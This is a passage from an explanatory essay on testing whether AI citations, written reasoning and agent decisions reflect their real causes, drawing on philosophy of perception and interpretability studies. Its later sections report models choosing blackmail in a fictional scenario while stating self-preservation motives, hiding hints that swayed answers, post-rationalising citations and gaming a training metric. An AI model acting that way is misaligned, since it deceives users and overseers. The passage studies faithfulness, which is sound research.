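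The second statement may look false because, if I₁ had occurred, it seems the scene would have been S₁ and the censor would have intervened. Le Catt replied that this is backtracking, the reasoning from effects to causes that Lewis had already excluded in the Screen. To evaluate the statement correctly, we keep everything as it was until just before the intermediate stage, including the scene and the monitoring signal. We then suppose that I₁ occurs instead of I₀, even if that takes a small violation of the laws of nature, and that events follow their normal course. The censor remains idle, so the experience is E₁.

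Under Le Catt's revised condition, someone sees if the scene causes matching experience as part of a suitable pattern of either overall or stepwise dependence. For stepwise dependence, it is enough that some choice of intermediate stages works. Two censors in a row, for example, may require two intermediate stages. With infinitely many censors, there might be no stage that works, but Le Catt thought we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such a case.

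A more practical limit of the condition is that the intermediate stage must change after the monitoring signal has branched off but before the censor would intervene. Le Catt expected a large enough gap between the two because he assumed the censor was separate from the mechanism of sight. If the censor is part of that mechanism, he wrote, neither intuition nor the revised condition gives a clear answer.

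### A fact the model already knew

Suppose three models are each given a leaflet that lists the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 4 g, and are asked, "What maximum daily dose does this leaflet give?" All three also learned the 4 g figure in training, and all three answer "4 g". The first takes its answer from the leaflet and uses memory only when there is no leaflet. The second also takes its answer from the leaflet, but a later stage replaces that figure with the remembered one if the two differ. The third ignores the leaflet and answers from memory.

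| Leaflet in the prompt | Memory fills gaps | Memory overrides | Ignores leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 4 g | 4 g | 4 g | 4 g |
| Missing | 4 g | 4 g | 4 g |
| Gives 3 g | 3 g | 4 g | 4 g |

None of these models changes its answer when the leaflet is deleted, so a removal test can't distinguish a model that read the leaflet from one that didn't. A swap test identifies the model that uses memory only to fill gaps. That model satisfies Lewis's condition because its answer would match many alternative leaflets, and a missing leaflet is an exception, like the laser beam.

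The model whose memory overrides the leaflet is the real counterpart of the Censor. With the 4 g leaflet, the override does nothing and the leaflet produces the answer, but the answer would have been the same with any other leaflet. This is no better than ignoring the leaflet by Lewis's original standard, though by Le Catt's the leaflet and the answer may still be connected in the right way. The answer isn't grounded, even though the leaflet produced it, because a grounded answer has to track relevant differences in the evidence.

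Trinh and colleagues found lower attribution scores after training models on the material behind some passages, but these scores are ambiguous in the same way. The models may have stopped using those passages, or they may have kept using them but become able to give the same answers without them.

### Testing stepwise dependence

Outputs alone can't distinguish the last two models in the table, but activation patching might. Suppose the overriding model has 30 layers, and by layer 10 it has copied the leaflet's figure into the hidden states at the question's positions. At layer 12 it compares this figure with the remembered one, and at layer 20 it replaces the leaflet's figure with the remembered one if they differ.

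The tester runs the model on the 3 g leaflet, saves the state that holds the figure at layer 15, and copies it into a run on the 4 g leaflet. In that run the comparison has already produced a match, so the override stays off and the model answers "3 g". The answer therefore depends on the state, which depends on the leaflet. In the model that ignores leaflets, the patch has no effect. To show a pattern, the tester should repeat this with other figures and check that the answer changes to match each one.

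This is almost a literal version of Le Catt's thought experiment. The prompt still contains the 4 g leaflet, everything before layer 15 is unchanged, and the new state appears without its normal causes.

The choice of layer matters for the same reason as in the Censor. If the tester patches at layer 11, the comparison at layer 12 finds a mismatch and triggers the override. If the tester patches at layer 25, the state saved from the 3 g run already contains the replacement figure, 4 g. The answer is "4 g" in both cases, although the model does use the leaflet. If there are two overrides in a row, patching in a state saved from an ordinary run might not work at any layer. The tester might have to patch an early state, save the later state that results, and copy that into a fresh run.

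Real models fit this description less well. The hidden state at layer 15 may contain both the figure and a record of the mismatch, and copying both would trigger the override. Le Catt could stipulate that the monitoring signal stayed the same, but a tester has to find that signal and leave it out of the patch. There may also be no separate override. If a model gradually combines the leaflet with its own memory over many layers, the censor is part of the mechanism, and it is no longer clear whether Le Catt's condition is met. Patching can still measure how much the answer depends on each state, but it can't settle whether the result should count as the equivalent of seeing.

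### Two routes from the image to the answer

A backup can also exist entirely inside a model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) examined two routes by which information from an image can reach the last position, where the model predicts its answer. On the direct route, the information moves straight from the image positions to the last position. On the text-mediated route, it passes through the question's positions first.

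The researchers mainly studied Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on three tasks: recognizing an object, describing where one object is relative to another, and locating a single object in the picture. Each task had a version with simple colored shapes and one with more varied images, mostly photographs. They ran three experiments:

- In the conflict test, they took two images with different correct answers and copied the states at the question's positions, in every layer, from one run into the other. The image positions then favored one answer and the question's positions favored the other.
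- In the noise test, they replaced the image with random noise and copied in the question's states from a run with the real image.
- In the knockout test, they blocked one connection at a time in every layer.

| Task and images | Conflict test: answer followed the question's positions | Noise test: accuracy | Last position can't read image: change in accuracy | Question can't read image: change in accuracy |
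|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 3% | 82% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position, shapes | 98% | 100% | 0 | −10.5 points |
| Relative position, varied images | 91% | 95% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Location, shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Location, photographs | 90% | 96% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

The conflict test suggests that the model recognizes objects by the direct route and works out relative positions by the text-mediated route. The route it uses for location depends on the images. The researchers suggest this is because photographs contain distracting objects, so the model may need to identify the right object before it can locate it.

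Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition towards the text-mediated route, but rewording the question did not. The main findings held for the larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

In the recognition results, the answer almost always followed the image positions when the two routes conflicted. Yet blocking the last position from reading those positions did not hurt recognition, and the question's states alone were usually enough to recover the answer. *Pathways* concludes that the text-mediated route serves as a fallback, and warns that ablation (disabling part of a model) can show "what models could do rather than what they normally do".

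In the noise test, the model scored 100% on the location of shapes because the researchers considered only four answers, top, bottom, left and right, one of which was always correct. The model's preferred answer was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. The evidence that the direct route can take over from the text-mediated route is also weaker than the evidence for the reverse. Blocking the last position from reading the question changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, even on tasks that normally use the text-mediated route. The direct route may have taken over, but the information may instead have passed through formatting tokens, which the researchers left unblocked.

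The conflict test shows which route prevails when the two disagree, and *Pathways* treats that route as the one the model normally uses. This inference is reasonable, but in an ordinary run both routes carry information from the same image and don't conflict. If both contribute when they agree, the test could miss the weaker one's contribution.

Unlike the Censor, this backup responds to the image. If the picture had shown a cup instead of a book, both routes would have carried "cup", and the answer would have changed. The model's answers therefore depend on the image by Lewis's original standard, and the backup can hide only their dependence on a particular route.

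### Why other studies found so little in the text

In the blue banana experiments, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed most answers by copying the image positions but almost none by copying the text positions. Naming a visible color is much closer to recognizing an object than to comparing positions, so *Pathways* would predict a direct route here. The result need not contradict the text-mediated results.

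The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. On the relative position task, the information moved from the image positions to the question's positions in the middle layers, so patching the text earlier would have had little effect and patching the image later would have had none. The banana study copied states at layers where the color was still mostly at the image positions, so it can't rule out a later transfer to the text.

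Other studies are also consistent with the text-mediated route. For example, Wang and Xu shifted answers about an object's location by intervening at the word that named the object. In counting experiments, the question's positions needed access to the image, but a direct answer's positions didn't. This knockout result alone doesn't show which route the model normally uses, because blocking the direct route in *Pathways* did no harm even when the model normally used it.

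*Pathways* cites earlier studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which researchers disabled the main components of text-only models and other components partly compensated. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect. The text-only models still performed worse, whereas the vision-language models often lost no performance.

### Making a difference and producing an effect

The dispute over the Censor is partly about what causation is. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* draws on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two concepts of causation. In the first, a cause makes a difference to its effect, as in Lewis's account. The paper argues that seeing requires the second, in which a cause produces its effect through a physical process, such as a transfer of energy.

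Its version of the Censor uses a device that stimulates a person's brain to create the experience of a clock. A real clock is on the shelf, and a detector responds to it by delaying the device. Light from the clock causes the experience before the device acts, although the person would have had the same experience without the clock. According to the paper, the person obviously sees the clock.

Its other main example, the Detector, reverses this. The device causes the experience, and the detector would switch the device off if there were no clock. Because there is a clock, the detector does nothing. The experience depends on the clock, but no energy passes from the clock to the experience. According to the paper, this is not seeing. The person, the clock and the physical relations between them could be exactly the same as in Grice's case of brain stimulation, and it seems odd that adding an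 inactive detector could turn a hallucination into sight.

The production account has trouble with holes, shadows and perfectly black objects, which don't seem to send light to the eye. It also has trouble with ordinary causes that work through absences, as when a shot to the heart kills by depriving the brain of oxygen. The paper accepts that absences can be causes elsewhere but makes an exception for perception. It even concludes that much of what we call perception is veridical hallucination if the brain works by predictive processing, a theory on which higher stages of vision receive a signal only when their predictions are wrong. Readers may reasonably take this conclusion as an objection to the account.

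A test of models that required production would exclude good cases. Suppose an X-ray system answers "no" by default and changes to "yes" only when it detects fluid. Its "no" to a clear X-ray resembles the Detector, because the answer depends on the absence of a signal. But the system still distinguishes X-rays with fluid from those without, and a doctor has no reason to trust its "no" less than its "yes". It is also unclear what would count as an absence in a computer, where a stored 0 is as much a physical state as a stored 1.

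### Holding other factors fixed

Other accounts still require a cause to make a difference, but they test for this while holding some factors at their actual values. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a well-known version for deciding what caused a particular event, which philosophers call actual causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But his rock never hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

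The same move works for the leaflet. Let x be the 4 g leaflet, x′ the 3 g leaflet, and C(x) the state of the override when the model runs on x, which is off. Then:

Y(x, C(x)) = 4 g

Y(x′, C(x)) = 3 g

Y(x′, C(x′)) = 4 g

The difference between the first two lines is the natural direct effect from the previous section, with the override as the mediator. It shows that, with the override off, the leaflet caused the answer. The last line shows that the answer would still have been "4 g" if the override had been able to respond. A tester could measure all three by freezing the override's state, if the override is separate enough to find.

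Lewis's objection to holding the censor's idleness fixed also applies here, because the result depends on which factors the tester holds fixed. But both comparisons can be correct, since they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to know where the figure came from can hold the override fixed, while a hospital about to update its leaflets needs to let the override respond, as it will in practice.

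### What people think seeing requires

Philosophers have often supported theories of perception by appealing to what everyone would call seeing. The small experiment by Roberts and colleagues that included Grice's clock also tested whether it matters if something blocks the view. On the 10-point scale, average agreement that you see the object was 2.1 for a pillar behind a mirror and 2.4 for a dog in front of someone wearing a virtual reality headset. Agreement was higher when nothing blocked the view, at 4.4 for the clock and 4.7 for a snake that matched a drug-induced hallucination. Stating explicitly that the experience would have been the same without the object made no significant difference.

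In a Brains Blog symposium, Aaron Henry pointed out that a lack of counterfactual dependence doesn't rule out causation. Some participants might have assumed that the clock caused the experience and the scientist was only a backup, which would make the case like the Censor.

The wording in a larger follow-up makes that reading harder to defend. *Reflective Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception across Sensory Modalities* (Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, 2020) reports two online experiments with adults in the United States, based on responses from 605 and 584 people. In the main visual case, your optic nerve doesn't work, a drug makes it look as if there is a pillar in front of you, and by chance there is one. Other participants read similar stories about hearing a bird or smelling a rose. Everyone also rated a version in which something blocked the object. In the first experiment,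 the blocked versions redirected the sight, sound or smell of a second object, for example with a mirror. In the second experiment, they only added a barrier, such as a wall.

The researchers also looked separately at 270 people in each experiment who had passed extra checks. They had solved three puzzles designed to reward careful thought and had denied that someone hallucinating an elephant sees an actual elephant. The table shows how many people agreed, at least slightly, that you perceive the actual object.

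| Participants | Object blocked | Nothing in the way |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | 12% | 28% |
| First experiment, passed extra checks | 7% | 23% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 14% | 30% |
| Second experiment, passed extra checks | 7% | 22% |

Most people agreed with Grice that there is no perception in either version. But a substantial minority disagreed when nothing blocked the object, and careful thinkers were only somewhat less likely to disagree. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of seeing fits a weaker requirement, that nothing blocks the object, better than a requirement that the object causes the experience.

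Neither study tested the Censor case, in which the eye works and the object does cause the experience. The claim that most people would call this case seeing still rests on an informal survey that Lewis reported under a pseudonym, and on other philosophers' impressions.

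## Testing citations and written reasoning

Readers often use a model's citations to learn where an answer came from, and its written reasoning to learn how the model reached it. But the model generates both in the same way as the answer, so they can be misleading even when the answer is right. The mirages in "Removing the input" included detailed observations about images that didn't exist. A tester can check citations and reasoning by altering the cited passages or the reasoning and running the model again.

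### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the sentence. Suppose a model is given several passages and asked for the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" from memory, then looks for a passage that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct because the passage states that Berlin is the capital, but it isn't faithful because the passage played no part in producing the answer.

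A post-rationalised citation is one attached to an answer that the model didn't derive from the cited passage. It does little harm while the passage and the model's memory agree. But if a hospital changes the dose in a leaflet, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose while citing the new leaflet.

Most evaluations check only whether citations are correct, usually by having another model judge whether the passage supports the sentence. To check faithfulness, a tester has to intervene. Wallat and colleagues argue that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited passage should change the sentence, or at least how the model arrives at it, and adding irrelevant documents should not affect the citation. Swap tests and leave-one-out scores address the first condition, and the experiment by Wallat and colleagues addresses the second.

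### The planting probe

The experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. The tester copies a few words from a cited statement and appends them to a passage that the model didn't cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

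Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give cited answers. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had predicted to be relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The 57% is how often one model cited a relevant document it had previously ignored, after researchers had added words from the model's own answer to it. It excludes the 30 to 37% of cases in which the researchers couldn't find the original statement in the new answer, and it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless presents it as the share of citations that are post-rationalised in current systems that answer from retrieved documents. This reading is easy to take from the original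 abstract, which reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness.

Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so the altered document could gain a citation without the original source losing one. The 57% figure therefore doesn't mean that 57% of citations moved, either.

### Measuring what the planting caused

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the probe with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only if the original source lost it. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although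 the article was still in the prompt.

They also added a control to find out how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The main version of the test planted words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. Removing the words restores the original prompt, so the model should repeat its original answer, apart from any run-to-run variation, and the control rate is zero by construction. The attributable rates were 14.0 percentage points on Natural Questions, 9.1 on QAMPARI, 14.8 on HAGRID and 2.9 on RAGTruth. The first three collections use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses other web pages, so a rate from one collection may not apply to another.

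In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan copied words from one sentence of the answer into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did in 79 to 90% of cases. The rate without the planted words was 100%, because they had selected only passages that the answer already cited, so planting reduced the rate by 10 to 21 points. Without this control, the result would have looked like strong evidence of post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for citations of the same statement, so their 55% doesn't have this particular fault.

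A third version replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted the words there. This control needed new runs because the unrelated passage might have attracted citations by itself. Without the planted words, four models together cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The other three models were search agents that different teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. These are the attributable rates in the main version of the test, in percentage points:

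| Questions | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful by this measure. Only R-Search on RAGTruth differed statistically significantly from the original model, and its rate was 3 points worse. This is unsurprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward for its answer.

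However, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, half the original rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

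### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation shows that the model's choice of citation responds to matching words, but not where the answer came from before the tester planted anything. Suppose the model got Heath Ledger's name from the article about him, then chose a citation by looking for a passage with similar wording. The original citation would be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the article supports the answer and helped produce it, but the citation could still move to the cartoon. Conversely, a model could answer entirely from memory and then always cite the passage that best supports its answer. Its citations would pass the probe even though they were all post-rationalised.

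Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because the passage now contains words from the claim and the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages. This is a weak defense in the Joker case, because the planted fragment doesn't name the role or the film and a much better source was available. The defense would be stronger if the four planted words happened to state the whole claim, but the researchers haven't checked by hand how often that happens.

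Testing whether the article produced the answer requires a swap test, such as replacing the article with a version that names another actor. If the model still answers "Heath Ledger" and cites the article, the citation is now also incorrect. But the article may still have produced the original answer, with the model's memory only as a backup cause.

Experiments on a model's internal states also suggest that citing and answering can be partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a relevant or irrelevant sentence as the document. They used activation patching to find which internal states made the model more likely to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence. One important state was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, so this state probably recorded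 whether the name had also appeared in the document.

They then increased the output of the components they had found by 20%. This restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, so the model's tendency to cite can change while its answer stays the same. The evidence that citations depend mostly on matching names is weaker, because the irrelevant sentences were about different subjects and patching was therefore bound to favor components that respond to the name. A sentence about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a better control.

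### Citation errors in research agents

Finding the source of a bad citation is harder when several agents have handled the text. In a typical deep research system, searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, presented a way to trace errors through three such systems. Their method uses GPT-5 mini as a judge. For each sentence that an agent wrote, the judge does the following:

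1. It finds every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the input doesn't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It identifies the citations attached to each supporting passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations.
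5. It keeps only the passages covered by those citations and checks for support again. If support is missing, the citations are absent or insufficient.

To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with the agent that wrote the report. If that agent's sentence passes all the checks, the method moves back to the agents that supplied the supporting passages.

The method does not intervene on the research system. Steps 3 and 5 remove passages from what the judge reads, but the agent wrote its sentence with all of them present. The judge can therefore show that a sentence lacks support in the agent's input, but not that the agent would have written something else given different input. Human annotators agreed with the method's verdict on 76% of 50 sentences.

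In AI-Q, the method attributed 84.7% of the final report's errors to the orchestrator. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of the sentences sampled from its output, compared with 71% for the researcher agents. This may be partly because the method traces backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A developer could test an attribution counterfactually by correcting one agent's output, rerunning the later agents and checking whether the error disappears.

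Hirsch and colleagues did intervene when they tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the web pages, and the other added an instruction not to use uncited information. The share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain part of the gain, although using the same questions makes the comparison more precise than those errors suggest. This share also measures whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful.

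### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can mediate between the prompt and the answer, and a tester can edit it far more easily than a hidden state. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two 2023 studies that established the main approaches. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that the effect on answers varied greatly between tasks.

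Suppose a clinic has three rooms with four beds each and adds five more beds. A model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17" and answers 17. In a truncation test, the tester deletes the second calculation and asks for an answer immediately. In an error-insertion test, the tester changes 12 to 14 and has the model continue from there. If it answers 19, it has followed the inserted error. (The same method could help with the counting experiments in "Following the input's effect through the model". A tester could change one written "blue" to "red", block access to the image, and check whether the count of blue objects falls by one.)

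Truncation shows that much written reasoning comes after the model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every reasoning step. Models often moved from changeable guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

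In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to correct answers. They cut the text off after the altered step and made the model continue from there, so that it couldn't start again in a new turn.

| Questions | Model's ordinary accuracy | Inserted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
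| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The pattern suggests that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard for them. The three rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers altered numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two collections. They therefore also tested false statements in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in difficult arithmetic, which did so 64.5% of the time. The 40.9% may be too high, since human annotators who checked a random sample found a rate of 24% for BBH, where the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators still found lower rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

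### Why the answer may stay the same

An unchanged answer can mean that the model didn't need the written reasoning for that question, as when it can work out 3 × 4 + 5 internally. Jia and Mu point out that their test measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. The original steps might match that computation exactly and still have no influence on the answer.

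The model may also have read the error and corrected it, which is hard to distinguish from ignoring it. Jia and Mu asked a judge model to sort the continuations that still reached the right answer, using four versions of the instructions. Depending on the version, the judge labeled from 4% to 89% of them as ignoring the error. Two human annotators agreed most with the version that gave 89%.

The result of editing a model's reasoning can depend on where the inserted text comes from. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tried to discourage models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns into their reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses had small, unstable effects, while sentences the model had generated at the same point had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.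 A tester who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

Deleting a step has a similar weakness, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as the model declaring that its survival came first, were easy to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing planning statements had a larger effect. These results are evidence against assuming that the model's stated motive caused its choice.

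A model's answers can also become more sensitive to changes in its written reasoning without the reasoning getting better. In *CRoS* (2026), researchers rewarded models during training for changing their answers when their reasoning was truncated. These models wrote about 350 tokens of reasoning or fewer, compared with 1,890 when the reward was for correct answers, and often failed to derive the answer explicitly. Rewarding changes after inserted errors reduced the share of responses with self-correction from 18% to 12%. A model that never checks its work will follow an inserted error more reliably, which raises its score.

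### Hints and disclosure

A hint test changes the prompt instead of the reasoning. The tester asks a question normally, then asks it again with a hint that favors a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester reads the reasoning to see whether the model acknowledged the hint. Although adding the hint is an intervention, the tester still has to interpret the reasoning to decide whether the model disclosed it.

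Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer or an answer key obtained without permission. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the answer switched. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

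| Hint | Switched answers | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

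The classifiers differ most on the professor hint, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" has mentioned the hint without stating that its answer depended on it.

Comparisons between studies require just as much care. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time, and cites a 2025 figure of 39% from Chen and colleagues. But Young used more explicit hints and a different classifier, and the model may have changed between the studies.

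Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because Young ran each question only once without one. When the hint was a supposed earlier answer, switches occurred in just 11% of runs. If 3% of runs would have switched to the same option by chance, more than a quarter of those switches would involve no influence for the model to disclose. Excluding them would raise the disclosure rate for this hint from 35.5% to about 49%.

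The result also depends on whether the tester reads the model's separate thinking text or only the answer shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the thinking text referred to the hint but the visible answer didn't. Both referred to it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%.

### Reasoning that matters but leaves something out

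Suppose a doctor adds a note to the X-ray prompt saying that a senior colleague suspects fluid. The model writes that the angle at the base of the lung looks blurred, and answers "yes". When a tester deletes the sentence about the angle, the answer changes to "no". The answer depended on that sentence, but the colleague's opinion may be the reason the model wrote it. So an answer can depend on the written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out part of what caused the answer.

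Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these influences by treating the written reasoning as a mediator and measuring changes in the probability of the hinted answer. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by inserting the hint-influenced reasoning into a prompt without the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The researchers had selected reasoning that didn't appear to mention the hint, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without naming it. In several cases the direct effect was at least as large, so the hint also affected the answer without changing the reasoning.

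The judge that selected these examples was poor at recognizing disclosure, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed more than two thirds of the real disclosures. The researchers repeated some other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Macar and colleagues traced the same kind of influence sentence by sentence. They took 40 examples in which a model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer because of a hint but didn't mention the hint in its reasoning. They copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible, so a reader looking for one false or suspicious step could easily find nothing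 wrong. Hints also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint often makes reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything that affected an answer. As evidence, they sampled several responses to each question and checked whether any of them disclosed the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, the chance of at least one disclosure reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. However, if samples are independent, a model that discloses the hint in only 13% of its responses has about a 90% chance of disclosing it at least once in 16, and a user who reads one response would usually not see it disclosed.

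Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is not a reliable substitute. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the thinking text of three open models as they listed, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. One sentence gave hatred of humans as a reason to leave out Einstein, and another gave the milder reason that political propaganda had exploited his name. Without insertions, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The insertions reduced this rate by 56 to 93 percentage points. This effect was much larger than that of Macar and colleagues' handwritten edits, perhaps because each inserted sentence stated exactly what to leave out.

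The researchers then asked why the item was missing. Only 1 to 18% of responses acknowledged the hateful reason. The rest tended to give unrelated explanations, such as wanting to include a variety of scientific fields. The models acknowledged the milder reasons more often, but the rate ranged from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 71% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

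## Testing agents that gather their own evidence

In most of the tests so far, the tester chose the evidence and the model answered once. An agent chooses much of its own evidence by deciding what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. If a tester changes one tool result, the agent may then search for something different and base its final decision on different evidence. That decision reflects the changed result, whatever the agent found because of it, and random variation that can build up over dozens of steps.

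Reading the record of a run doesn't separate these influences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that people or models commonly explain agent failures by reading finished runs and naming a cause. They argue that the tester should instead stop a run partway, change only the history the agent can see, and let the run continue.

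### Replaying one decision or rerunning the task

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent looks up the charge, finds a record that marks it as a duplicate, checks the refund policy and issues the refund. To test whether the refund depended on the record, the tester changes it so that the charge appears to be for a separate order. But the customer's invoices, in another database, still show that the charge is a duplicate.

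In a replay from a fixed point, the tester restores the original run to the moment before the refund, replaces the record in the agent's history and makes the agent decide immediately. In a full rerun, the tester changes the record in the database and starts the task again. Imagine 100 runs of each kind:

| Test | Refunds with the original record | Refunds with the changed record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
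| Replay of the decision | 95 | 10 | 85 points |
| Full rerun | 95 | 64 | 31 points |

The difference is smaller in the full rerun because the agent checks the invoices in 60 of the 100 runs with the changed record, finds that the charge is a duplicate after all, and issues the refund. In the other 40 runs, it decides from the record alone and issues the refund in four (10%).

Both figures are correct. Let r be the original record, r′ the changed one, and L(r) what the agent looks up after reading r. Then, with Y as the probability of a refund:

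replay = Y(r′, L(r)) − Y(r, L(r)) = −0.85

full rerun = Y(r′, L(r′)) − Y(r, L(r)) = −0.31

These are the direct and total effects from "Following the input's effect through the model", with the later lookups as the mediator. The replay shows that the original decision depended heavily on the record, while the rerun shows that the invoices often acted as a backup. A company that wants to know how much harm a faulty record would do needs the rerun, because its agents will have the same chance to recover.

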